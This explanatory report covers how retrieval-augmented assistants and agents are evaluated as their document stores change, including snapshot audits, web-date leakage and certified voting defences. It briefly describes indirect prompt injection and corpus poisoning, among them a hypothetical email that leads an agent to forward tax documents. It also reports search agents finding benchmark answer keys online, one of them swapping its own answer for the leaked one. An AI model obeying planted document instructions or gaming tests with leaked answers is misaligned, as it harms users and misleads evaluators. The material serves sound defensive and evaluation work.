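# Evaluating AI systems that depend on changing documents

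## How documents shape a system's behaviour, and what a test before release measures

Many AI systems answer questions or take actions based on texts they read when they are used. A government chatbot searches official guidance before it replies, an office assistant looks through a worker's email, and a browsing agent opens web pages. A system's document store is everything it can read in this way, including an indexed library, an inbox, the open web and any notes the system has saved for itself. The store changes from day to day, while the language model stays as its developer trained it.

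Before release, testers ask the system questions and count its mistakes, but the count depends on the documents the system had that week. According to *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), researchers usually measure accuracy as if the model and the documents did not change.

A fictional benefits office has bought such an assistant. It answers questions from a library of policy documents, reads the office inbox to draft replies, and searches the web when the library doesn't have an answer. The library has a close counterpart in GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), from the Government Digital Service, announced the chatbot's launch in the GOV.UK mobile app.

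### From a question to an answer

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages and a language model answers with those passages in its input. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that RAG is appealing because a model's knowledge is fixed when training ends, but a searchable collection can still take in a client's files or yesterday's news.

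Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into short passages called chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, *When Knowledge Changes*, 2026). A database of these lists forms the index. In October 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said the index of GOV.UK Chat covered about 100,000 pages, or roughly 700,000 chunks.

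When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into numbers too. The retriever, the component that picks which documents the model receives, then finds the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists of numbers as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems add a keyword search, which works better for names and reference numbers. A second pass may reorder the results. In GOV.UK Chat, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a weighting by document type moves more current and relevant content up the list.

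Software pastes only the top few chunks into the prompt, the text that the model receives, under a line such as "Based on the following context, answer the question", and the model writes its answer. Kim and colleagues used one chunk by default, and *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used five. Perhaps five chunks out of 700,000 reach the model. A new page can push the right passage from fifth place to sixth, and the answer can change even though nobody edited the page that contains the passage.

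The index can also lag behind the documents. *LENS* (2026) found that systems that kept an old index after the collection had grown lost most of their ability to answer from the new documents, while systems that searched the raw text could use them immediately. To avoid this lag, the government's publishing software automatically sends each new or revised page to GOV.UK Chat's index.

### Inboxes, the web and saved notes

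A basic RAG system searches once and then answers. Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines from agents by who decides the order of steps. The designer of a pipeline sets the order in advance, whereas the model in an agent chooses as it goes whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The documents an agent reads first therefore affect what it looks for next, as well as its answer. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes agents that take actions on a user's behalf, so a document can also affect those actions.

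For evaluation, though, the difference that matters most is who can write to the store.

| Store | Who can write to it | What the operator can do about changes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy library | Staff with publishing rights | Review and log every edit |
| Inbox | Anyone who knows the address | Filter messages, but not choose what arrives |
| Open web | Anyone with a website, or a comment box on someone else's | Restrict which sites the system opens |
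| Saved notes | The system itself, from what it has read and heard | Inspect, log and delete notes |

The library is the least risky of these sources. GOV.UK Chat draws only on official guidance, and the Government Digital Service (2025) reminded departments that its answers depend on how well their teams write. An inbox has no such control over who contributes. Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, draws on a worker's emails, files, chats and meetings, and Microsoft says its personal index also includes documents that mention the user. A stranger can therefore put text in front of the system by sending an email. OpenAI gives the hypothetical case of an email that tricks a browser agent into forwarding tax documents to the attacker. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, a system follows instructions hidden in a document it was only supposed to read.

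Saved notes are riskier than they look, because a system may keep using them after its documents change. Microsoft's *What can Copilot do?* lists saved preferences and details from earlier chats among the things that may shape a reply. If the benefits assistant saves a note of an earnings limit in March, it may still rely on that note in May, even if the library has changed since.

### What the test estimates

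Kim and colleagues write a retrieval system's answer as y = G(q, R(q, C)): the retriever R searches the documents C for the question q, and the generator G, the language model, answers from what comes back. Settings govern both parts. Put a date on the documents, and allow for agents that search several times, and the behaviour of the system at time t becomes

answer = f(M, S, q, Dₜ)

where M is the model, S the settings (prompt, chunk size, number of chunks, tools), q the question and Dₜ the document store at that time. The store as it stood at one recorded moment is a snapshot. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, give an example of why Dₜ belongs in the formula. They held the model identifier, the prompt and the retrieval policy fixed and enlarged only the searchable collection. A question that had twice produced the answer *The Devastator* then twice produced *The Executor*,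 which is a different ship.

To count failures, testers also need an answer key. Call the right answer at time t aₜ(q), and the mix of questions that people ask at that time Qₜ. The office wants to know the failure rate in use:

r(t) = the probability that f(M, S, q, Dₜ) is wrong according to aₜ(q), for a question q drawn from Qₜ

The test before release gives something narrower:

r̂ = (number of the n test questions that fail with store D₀ and answer key a₀) / n

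Suppose 12 of 400 questions fail. The estimated failure rate is 3%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the testers drew the questions at random from all those people were asking at the time, that interval accounts for sampling error, but not for a different library. A bigger test doesn't solve this. With 40,000 questions, the margin would shrink to less than a fifth of a percentage point, but it would still be a margin around r(0). Applying the estimate to r(t) requires assuming that any changes since the test, in the documents or the people asking, hardly affect failures. That assumption is sometimes perfectly good, as when a department corrects its spelling, and sometimes badly wrong, but the test provides no evidence for it.

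If the collection keeps changing, a later tester may be unable to reproduce an earlier result. For this reason, *DRAGOn* (Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues, 2025) attaches every score on its public leaderboard to a numbered version of the data.

### Four changes that leave the version number alone

The most obvious change is that people add, edit or remove documents. Whether the answer should change depends on the edit, so stable answers alone are weak evidence that a system works well. Kim and colleagues expect a sound system to give the same answer after someone reformats an irrelevant page, to give a new answer after someone revises the relevant figure, and to express uncertainty once the supporting evidence is gone.

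The true answer can also change while the documents stay the same. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied genuine documents that had gone out of date, with no attacker involved. A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had got right without any documents. *RADAR* (2026) provides 500 questions for testing this kind of change, with a saved set of web pages for each date as the true answers change.

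Users also start asking different questions. A new benefit, for example, prompts questions that nobody thought of when writing the test. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) offers a way to separate the effect of new questions from that of changed documents by scoring three runs: old questions on the old collection, the same questions on the updated collection, and new questions on the updated collection. Because the first two runs use the same questions, a difference between their scores points to the documents.

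Finally, someone may plant hostile text. In the formula this is another change to Dₜ, but an average over ordinary documents doesn't predict its effect, because an attacker searches for the wording that does the most damage. Besides hiding instructions in documents, the attacker can use corpus poisoning, which means adding or editing documents so that the system gives a wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

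All four leave M and its version number unchanged. DSIT's description of GOV.UK Chat, for example, lists the exact release of the model, Claude Sonnet 4, including the date in its identifier, and a few lines later gives the size of a library that changes daily. Operators also adjust the settings S, and Kim and colleagues treat that as a further source of instability, but operators make those changes themselves and can record them in a change log.

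### One policy edit

Carer's Allowance is a weekly British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. Carers who earn more than a set limit cannot get it, and the right answer to a question about that limit depends on the year. In *Carer's Allowance explained*, the consumer organisation Which? gives the limit as £151 a week in 2024–25, £196 in 2025–26 and £204 in 2026–27.

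In March 2026 the benefits office tests its assistant with this question: "I earn £200 a week after deductions. Can I get Carer's Allowance?" The retriever finds the library's page on the allowance, the model reads that the limit is £196, and the assistant correctly answers no. The office records a pass.

On 6 April the limit rises. The Department for Work and Pensions told its decision makers in a memo, *Rates for Income Tax, UC Benefit Rates and Social Security Contributions* (2026), which covers Carer's Allowance in the last of its 19 numbered paragraphs, after the income tax bands and the limit on guarantee payments. Suppose the office adds the memo to its library but leaves the old page in place. In May a carer asks the same question that was used in the test. The old page ranks first because it is all about carers and their earnings. The chunk with the new limit is mostly about other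 things and ranks sixth, and the assistant passes only the top five chunks to the model. The model is given the old limit of £196 and answers no. The carer, who was entitled to claim, goes without a benefit that the charity Carers UK puts at £86.45 a week.

Leaving old text in place is quite common. In the same memo, the department asks staff to keep the new Universal Credit rates in mind when they read manual examples that contain benefit rates. A trained official can do that, but a model that receives the old example without the memo gets no indication that the figure needs correcting.

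Rerunning the March test would not expose the fault, because the answer key still lists "no" as correct. The wrong answer would pass, and an assistant that had found the memo and answered "yes" would fail. Whoever maintains the test has to revise the key whenever the policy changes, as well as repeat the questions.

### How testers score these systems

Exact match is the share of answers that equal the reference answer, usually after software removes differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. It is easy to compute and strict. If the reference is "£204", the answer "£204 a week" fails, so exact match mainly suits short factual answers.

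A score for the final answer also leaves the cause of a failure open. As Tang and colleagues point out, it lumps together evidence that the model ignored and evidence that the retriever never found. For the retriever alone, a common measure is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit the higher the useful passages rank. If relᵢ is the relevance of the passage in position i, then

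DCG@k = the sum, for i from 1 to k, of relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

and nDCG@k is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible ordering. With a single relevant passage, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it misses the top k. In the May example, nDCG@5 for the chunk with the new limit is 0, which puts the blame on the search and clears the model. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, used a variant that gives less credit for repeating facts already covered. Between snapshots of technical documentation from October 2024 and October 2025, the score of one leading retriever slipped from 0.503 to 0.480.

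The usual measure for hostile text is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on which attacks the testers thought to try and how many attempts an attacker gets. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Monitors that watch a system in use also need to be measured by their false-alarm rate, which is the share of checks that raise an alarm when nothing has gone wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm grows as checks are repeated. For a daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate, it reaches 79% over 30 independent checks.

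### Five views on keeping an evaluation valid

One view is that a test result applies only to the snapshot of documents used in the test, so testers must test again when the documents change. Another is that developers should build in limits that hold whatever the documents contain, for example by giving the benefits assistant no way to send a claimant's file outside the office. Advocates of continued evaluation would keep measuring after release, since only live use supplies the current documents and questions. Under a planned-change approach, which the EU AI Act includes, the provider describes in advance how the system may change and assessors approve that range. The last view is that a certificate should state a failure rate, the conditions under which it holds and an expiry date.

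## The view that a test result holds for one snapshot of the documents

If an answer depends on the document store as well as the model, a new store needs the same care as a new model. Ning and Li argue that rebuilding an index can amount to a release even when the model hasn't changed. On this view, the benefits office would give each state of its library a version number and keep that version unchanged during testing. It would compare answers based on the new version with those based on the version in use before letting the live assistant search the new one.

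The best argument for this procedure is that the office tests the documents it serves. In the notation for the failure rate, Dₜ stays equal to D₀ while the version is in use. New and edited pages wait in a staging copy until someone has tested them, so no untested change reaches a claimant. The right answers and the mix of questions can still change, so an approved version can give wrong answers if the rules change before the next version is ready.

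The April rise in the Carer's Allowance limit suits this arrangement because officials know the date in advance. The office can load the new figure into staging in March, correct the answer key, run the test and switch versions on 6 April. Urgent corrections suit it less well because the wrong answer stays live during testing. GOV.UK Chat takes the opposite approach and indexes automatically. An office could also let urgent edits through and test them afterwards, provided it records that the live store no longer matches the tested one.

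Records also help after something has gone wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises engineers to label every chunk with a version number and the time it was indexed. If a carer complains in June about an answer from May, staff can then find out which text the model received, restore that version and ask the question again. Without the labels, they can only ask the question with the June documents in place, and the assistant may well answer correctly.

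### What has to stay fixed

A snapshot has to include the text of each page as well as its address, because the text at an address can change. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) describes a search service for testing research agents. The service searches two fixed collections of web pages, and when an agent opens a page, it returns the text its crawler stored, even if the live page has since changed or disappeared.

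The chunks have to stay fixed as well. If software cuts pages into pieces of equal length, a new paragraph at the top of a page moves every boundary below it, and a benefit rate may end up in a different chunk from the date it applies to. The embeddings matter even more. These lists of numbers are not comparable between embedding models, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a separate index for each model. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) names the choice of embedding model and newly inserted data as the largest sources of variation in search results. Approximate search, which checks only part of the index, could return identical results on every run, although engineers often blame it for inconsistent results. It is therefore possible to freeze at least the search step.

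Changes in ranking are easier to overlook. BM25, a standard keyword method, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so adding a thousand pages about carers lowers the weight of "carer" and can reorder pages that haven't changed. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tests AI agents on forecasting events from a past date. To keep rankings fixed, it computes all word statistics from pages captured before that date, so the same query always returns the same list. An earlier system, RetroSearch, served stored pages in the order given by a live Google search. Its developers acknowledge that a page made prominent by later events could rise to the top, which would hint at what happened next.

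The next thing to freeze, after the ranking, is the exact text that goes into the prompt. Ning and Li gave the model each document's identifier, address and up to 1,200 characters of text with the spacing compressed, and kept this format throughout. A shorter limit could cut off the sentence that holds the answer. A freeze can also fail because of timing. In a database spread over several machines, new entries may not be searchable straight away, so a test that starts right after a rebuild may run on a partly updated index.

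Old versions must remain available for audits, but the live assistant shouldn't search them. According to *VersionRAG* (2025), an index that holds every version of a document without recording their order can return a mixture of versions. One solution is to keep two stores, as *LiveVectorLake* (Prajapati, 2026) does, with only current chunks in the fast search index and the history in cheaper storage. A query about a past date then takes up to two seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for a query about current documents.

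### Comparing two versions

A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. In Ning and Li's main test, about 75% of repeated answers from the same snapshot differed in wording and about 11% differed in meaning. If testers compared an old version with a new one by putting the same questions to both and counting the answers that differ, the count would include this ordinary variation.

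Their Snapshot Compatibility Audit subtracts it. Testers put each question twice to each snapshot, which gives two old answers and two new ones. Let k be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. For question i,

wᵢ = ½ [k(old₁, old₂) + k(new₁, new₂)]

cᵢ = ¼ [k(old₁, new₁) + k(old₁, new₂) + k(old₂, new₁) + k(old₂, new₂)]

D̂ = the average of wᵢ − cᵢ over all questions

Here wᵢ is agreement within a snapshot and cᵢ is agreement across the two snapshots. The result, D̂, is the excess answer churn, which is how much more answers differ between two snapshots than between repeated runs on the same snapshot. If the differences between the documents don't affect the answers, D̂ should be close to zero.

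Suppose the benefits office compares its March library with a version that also contains the April memo, and asks four questions.

| Question | March answers | Answers with the memo | w | c | w − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I earn £200 a week. Can I claim? | no, no | no, no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What is the earnings limit? | £196, £196 | £204, £204 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does a bonus count as earnings? | yes, no | yes, no | 0 | ½ | −½ |
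| Can I claim while studying? | no, no | no, yes | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Agreement averages 0.625 within snapshots and 0.5 across them, so D̂ is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. Half of all old-new pairs disagree, but the assistant's answers disagree three-quarters as often even when the library stays the same. The bonus question has a negative score because the assistant is close to guessing, and each snapshot happened to produce one yes and one no. If the first snapshot had produced two yeses and the second two noes, the score would have been 1. Ning and Li keep the negative values because dropping them would bias the average upwards.

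The first two rows show that churn does not measure correctness. All the positive churn comes from a correct update, while the wrong answer about £200 scores zero because it did not change. The office still needs a revised answer key to find out which answers should have changed.

### What Ning and Li found

For their main study, Ning and Li took 400 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and for a separate study they took 200 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The documents came from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, which the DeepResearchGym service had divided into seven parts, or shards. The system searched one shard, then three, then all seven, and passed the top eight documents to a DeepSeek model. They also asked every question without documents. They collected two answers to each question under each of the four conditions, for a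 total of 4,800 answers.

Ning and Li used a second model call to check whether answers meant the same thing, without indicating which snapshot they came from or which answer was correct. Before starting, they registered what would count as a positive result, including a churn of at least 3 points when they compared wording.

On Natural Questions, churn in meaning between one shard and seven was 10.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.2 to 13.4. Churn in wording was 6.4 points. Exact match fell by only 1.5 points, so a team that tracked only accuracy would probably have approved the new index.

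Accuracy moved so little because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Ning and Li paired the answers from the two snapshots, which gave 800 comparisons. In 46 of them a matching answer stopped matching, and in 34 the reverse happened. Accuracy therefore fell by only 12 out of 800, or 1.5 points, although 80 pairs had changed. In another 155 pairs, the system replaced one non-matching answer with a different one, which doesn't affect accuracy. Some of these changes are ordinary variation, so Ning and Li rely on D̂ for their main claim.

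They also looked for stable flips, where both old answers agree with each other, both new answers agree with each other, and every old answer differs in meaning from every new one. They found 40 among the 400 questions. These account for 10.00 of the 10.25 points, so nearly all the churn came from a tenth of the questions. For 35 of the 40, none of the four answers matched the reference, so the flip could not affect exact match. Not all the flips were harmful. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system went from twice answering that it didn't know to twice giving the correct name, Polly Walker.

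The effect on TriviaQA was smaller but in the same direction, with 2.1 points of churn in meaning and 5 stable flips in 200, while exact match rose by 1.25 points. A second DeepSeek model, tested on 100 of the Natural Questions, had 8.75 points of churn while its exact match rose by 3 points.

The evidence that accuracy can hide changed answers is therefore quite strong, but the size of the effect in other systems is much less certain. Growing an index from one shard to seven is a drastic change. On average, only 1.19 of the eight documents passed to the model stayed the same, and a weekly update to a benefits library would replace far fewer. The study also covers only one search service, one order of adding shards and one family of models. It added pages but did not correct, refresh or delete any, and those are most of the changes in a policy library. The comparison by Kuissi and colleagues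 of documentation a year apart is closer to that case, though it measured retrieval and not answers. The system in the shard study was also not well tuned, since it matched the references slightly more often with no documents than with all seven shards. No human checked the study's judgments of meaning, although an OpenAI model agreed with 95.7% of a sample of 1,400.

Ning and Li turn the audit into a release procedure. A team freezes both versions and the questions, collects at least two answers per question from each version, and compares them blind. Staff then read the stable flips and any other changes that could do serious harm. Ning and Li set no universal threshold for blocking a release, because churn shows only that two versions are not interchangeable. The benefits office might accept fifty flips caused by new rates but reject a version because of a single flip in which the system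 now tells eligible carers not to apply.

### Freezing the web

The benefits assistant also searches the web, which the office can't put in a staging copy. A search engine's date filter is supposed to return only pages from before a chosen day, but it can let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, with the cutoff set at the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one returned page contained major information from after the cutoff. For 41% and 55% respectively, a page contained the answer itself.

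The filters failed in several ways. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, passed a 2021 cutoff even though its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar linking to news from December 2023. Some pages displayed the wrong date. Omissions could also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war strongly suggested that none had broken out by 2024.

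These leaks had a large effect on scores. El Lahib and colleagues measured forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. Their model scored 0.24 with clean documents and about 0.11 with the leaky ones. The same model both judged the leaks and made the forecasts, so the two tasks may have shared some errors, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. For the benefits office, the equivalent risk is that an old page about Carer's Allowance passes a filter for March 2026 but shows the limit from April.

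Stored copies are safer, and Perplexity, an AI search company, offers them through a product called Time Machine. According to AI in Testing Daily's *Freezing Search, Agent Discovery, and Data Retention* (2026), customers choose a cutoff date up to 365 days back under standard pricing and receive saved snapshots instead of live pages. Perplexity reported that nearly 99% of pages had snapshot dates and that leakage of later information was below 0.5%. In its test on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, a system scored 0.94 with the live web and 0.77 with Time Machine, probably because live pages had already reported the outcomes of many of the events. The one-year window limits the product's use for audits. An office that sets a test's cutoff in March 2026 can repeat the test that winter, but by the summer of 2027 it would need its own saved copies.

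Wang, Wang and Deng tried to get both control and breadth. Half of each list of results comes from an archive of about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all from before the forecast date. The other half comes from a live search, filtered by a language model that removes pages containing later information without seeing the question or its answer. In the runs that used only live search, the model removed 16% of about 300,000 pages. A stricter second review of 3,087 pages found 14 that the model should have removed. The archive gives the same results each time, but the live results still depend on what the search engine finds that day.

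### Browsing tests with a fixed collection

Researchers who want to compare agents, rather than check a particular product, can replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, argue that when every agent uses its own live search, scores depend on both the model and the search engine, and nobody can repeat the test later. They built a version with 100,195 saved documents, some containing the evidence and many more chosen to distract.

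The fixed collection let the researchers change one part of the system at a time. With OpenAI's GPT-5, replacing keyword search with an embedding model raised accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. Since the questions, documents and language model stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the retriever. That conclusion would have been much harder to support on the live web.

To build the collection, an AI model searched for pages that supported each known answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking them. Questions dropped out when the model found no evidence, when software couldn't save a page or when the students couldn't complete the chain of clues. That left 830 questions, about two-thirds of the original set. Questions with obscure or awkwardly stored evidence were the most likely to drop out, so the frozen test may be somewhat easier than the original.

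Researchers still use this collection, along with larger ones. The tests in *CORE* (2026) included the same 830 questions and 100,195 documents, 232 other questions on a copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2023, and a version of BrowseComp-Plus with more than 553 million web documents. Other people had assembled that last collection without the questions in mind, which addresses the criticism that a collection built around a test is unrealistically tidy. Two agents searching the 2023 Wikipedia can be compared fairly, but their scores don't show how well they would do with Wikipedia as it is now.

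### When the test answers are online

A live search can also turn up the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave Perplexity's search agents questions from three public benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark, with answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and adopted that instead.

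To check that the copies had caused the higher scores, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Since only 3% of the questions were affected, this lowers the overall benchmark score by less than half a point, which matters mainly when the leading models have nearly equal scores. Blocking one site doesn't solve the problem, though. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on two of the three benchmarks were lower than with unrestricted search, so later pages were also raising scores.

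The problem is worse for older and more widely copied tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical benchmarks and distinguished between finding only a page that belongs to the benchmark, finding the question, and finding the question with its answer. On MedMCQA, taken from Indian medical entrance exams, their main agent found the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Across the benchmarks, they estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. That estimate depends on the leaked and unleaked questions being equally hard, which is difficult to verify.

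Finding an answer online doesn't always raise the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it got 99 right with search and 97 without. Anthropic saw the same thing when it corrected the BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test with several agents, Anthropic used a better detector and found 11 more answers that the system had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, the system still got 8 right, so marking all 11 wrong would have understated its ability. The corrected score was 86.57%, down from 86.81%.

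Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, full records of what an agent searched and opened, and restricted access to benchmarks. Some benchmarks also include a marker string in their files so that copies are easier to find. An office with a private test faces a simpler version of the same problem if a colleague saves the answer key in the shared library, because the assistant can retrieve it and score perfectly. If the library is frozen, testers can search it for the key before they begin.

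### Inboxes, ageing tests and cost

The procedure works best for a store whose owner controls what goes in. An inbox has no staging copy, because each message arrives as soon as it is sent. The office could copy an inbox on Monday and test the assistant on the copy, but by Tuesday the assistant would be reading messages that no tester had seen. Saved notes pose a similar problem, since the assistant writes them as it works. Ning and Li suggest applying their audit to changes in an agent's memory but have not tried it. They also warn that when an agent searches several times, a small difference at the first step may grow or disappear by the end.

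For these stores, the office can still log the exact text behind each answer and replay a failure afterwards. It can also test on many varied inboxes, but the results then apply only to inboxes like those in the sample. Neither method gives the assurance that comes with a promoted version of the library. An attacker has good reason to send something unlike the sample, so a snapshot test cannot support a promise about the next email.

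Another objection is that a frozen test doesn't reflect the documents users have now. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (2025) reports that an agent helping to complete scientific abstracts performed differently when its web search was set to different dates. The usual remedy is to keep making new frozen versions of the test. For DRAGOn, the Russian news benchmark, Chernogorskii and colleagues collect news daily and generate new questions from facts that are missing from the public database Wikidata. Their leaderboard can show results for one numbered version or combine several recent ones.

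If a test uses new questions each month, a fall in the score from 80% to 75% may mean that the system got worse or that the questions got harder. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* also tests the old questions on the new collection, which helps to separate these two explanations. The office would therefore keep a core of unchanged questions, update their answer key, and add new questions from recent enquiries.

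Testing every release can also be expensive. Collecting two answers to each of 400 questions from both the old and the new version produces 1,600 answers per release. If the library changes every day and each change counts as a release, that is 584,000 answers a year, not counting the work of reading the flips and correcting the answer key. If the law also requires a new assessment, that could cost far more than the answers.

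The office could halve the number of calls by reusing the stored answers from the previous release. But the company hosting the model may have changed something in the meantime, and the office would then wrongly blame the documents. For this reason Ning and Li recommend alternating between the two versions during a test. Indexing can also take less processing. In a small trial with 100 documents and five versions, Prajapati reprocessed only 10–15% of the content at each update. The reduction can be greater in systems that use a language model to build a network of facts from the documents. *VersionRAG* reports that one such system, GraphRAG, used at least 135,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for each added version, while a design that recorded only what had changed used fewer than 6,000.

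Running the search step first can save more work. In a pipeline that searches once, the documents affect the answer only through the passages in the prompt. If a question retrieves exactly the same passages from both versions of the documents, any difference between the answers is ordinary variation, so the evaluator doesn't need to generate them again. This would have saved nothing in Ning and Li's experiment, because no question kept the same eight documents. After a small edit to a policy library, though, most questions might not need new answers.

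Re-testing only the questions with new passages can miss answers that stay the same but are no longer correct. In the Carer's Allowance example, the retriever returned the same passages for the question about earning £200 a week before and after the memo, so the model never received the new limit. An office using this method would have skipped that question even though its correct answer had just changed. Whenever the rules change, someone who knows the policy has to mark the affected questions for re-testing, whatever the retriever returns.

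## The view that limits should hold whatever the documents say

Testing each version of a library does not cover the inbox. A limit on what the system can do avoids this problem because it does not depend on the documents. If the benefits assistant has no way to send files to outside addresses, a claimant's file stays in the office whatever tomorrow's emails contain. A snapshot test gives evidence about the failure rate f(M, S, q, D₀), while a limit applies to f(M, S, q, D) for every possible store D.

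No later edit to the documents can void such a statement. An engineer can still void it by connecting a new tool, but the office makes that kind of change itself and can record it. It is hard to find limits that are both provable and useful. For example, a system that refuses every question never gives a wrong answer but is useless. Researchers have tried to guarantee individual answers, the average failure rate and the actions a system can take, but only the limits on actions hold for any documents.

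### Voting across passages

An ordinary RAG system puts all its passages into one prompt, so a single hostile passage can affect what the model does with the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each passage separately, so a bad passage can spoil only the answer based on it. Software then combines the answers.

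For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. Suppose the benefits assistant retrieves ten passages to answer how many hours of care a week Carer's Allowance requires. Eight support the right answer, 35 hours, and two support 20. An attacker then replaces some passages with ones that support 20. In the worst case, all the replaced passages had supported the right answer.

| Passages replaced | Votes for 35 hours | Votes for 20 hours | Result |
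|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 35 hours |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 35 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 35 hours |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Tie |

Each replacement narrows the gap by two votes. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe against k′ replaced passages whenever a − b > 2k′. Here the gap is 6, which is enough for two replacements but not for three. The wording of the hostile pages makes no difference, because each page counts as only one vote.

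Free-text answers are harder to count, since "35 hours" and "at least 35 hours a week" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore takes the distinct keywords from each answer, drops those that appear in too few answers, and prompts the model to answer again from the remaining keywords, without the passages. Under the researchers' settings for short questions, a keyword has to appear in at least two answers when ten are usable.

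To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords a hostile passage could influence. Common keywords always stay on the list, and a keyword that appears only in the hostile passage never gets onto it. The attacker could push keywords in between over the threshold, so the researchers run the model on every combination of those. If all the resulting answers are correct, no single hostile passage can make the system wrong on that question. If there are more than 15 such keywords, there are too many combinations to check, and the question is not certified.

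The researchers tested 100 questions from each of their question-answering datasets, using ten Google results per question and allowing for one hostile passage. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the keyword method with a small Mistral model got 71% right when there was no attack, and 38% of the questions had a certificate. Ordinary RAG got 69% right and had no certificates. For about a third of the questions, RobustRAG was right but had no guarantee that one bad page wouldn't make it wrong. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to respond as ordinary RAG.

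### More accurate versions with weaker guarantees

The loss of accuracy looks larger with a stronger model. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, ran RobustRAG with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Without any attack, accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 77% with ordinary RAG to 71% with RobustRAG. For short biographies, which another model marked out of 100, the score fell from 81 to 61, probably because a list of keywords is a poor basis for writing several paragraphs.

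Their own method keeps whole passages. The model again answers from each passage alone, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, favoring higher-ranked passages in a tie, and gives that group to the main model. Without an attack, the method got 76% of the RealtimeQA questions right and scored 80 on the biographies. When the researchers put hostile instructions in the top-ranked passage, it got 70% of the RealtimeQA questions right, while ordinary RAG got 49%.

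The guarantee is weaker, though. It holds only if an attacker corrupts no more than a fifth of the passages, and even then the corrupt passages are only likely to be excluded, with a probability that approaches certainty as the number of passages grows. It also depends on the contradiction checker. With ten passages, two of them corrupt, the theorem's conditions require the checker to report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The checker that Shen and colleagues used scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on examples designed to be difficult. Those scores measure something slightly different, but they suggest little margin for error. An attacker can also try to fool the checker.

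*PRA-RAG* (2026) aims to limit how far poisoned text can shift the overall meaning of retrieved passages by combining numerical representations of small groups of them. By default, its experiments retrieved eight passages and poisoned one (20%, rounded down). Like most work on certified retrieval, it focuses on cases where only a few passages are bad.

### When the majority is out of date

A vote certificate is a result for one snapshot, calculated by Xiang and colleagues from clean passages and a known correct answer. Under the voting rule above, it also covers any store in which no more than k′ of the passages for that question have changed. A small edit to a policy library may well fall within that range. Ning and Li's enlarged index, which replaced most of the passages for a typical question, is far outside it.

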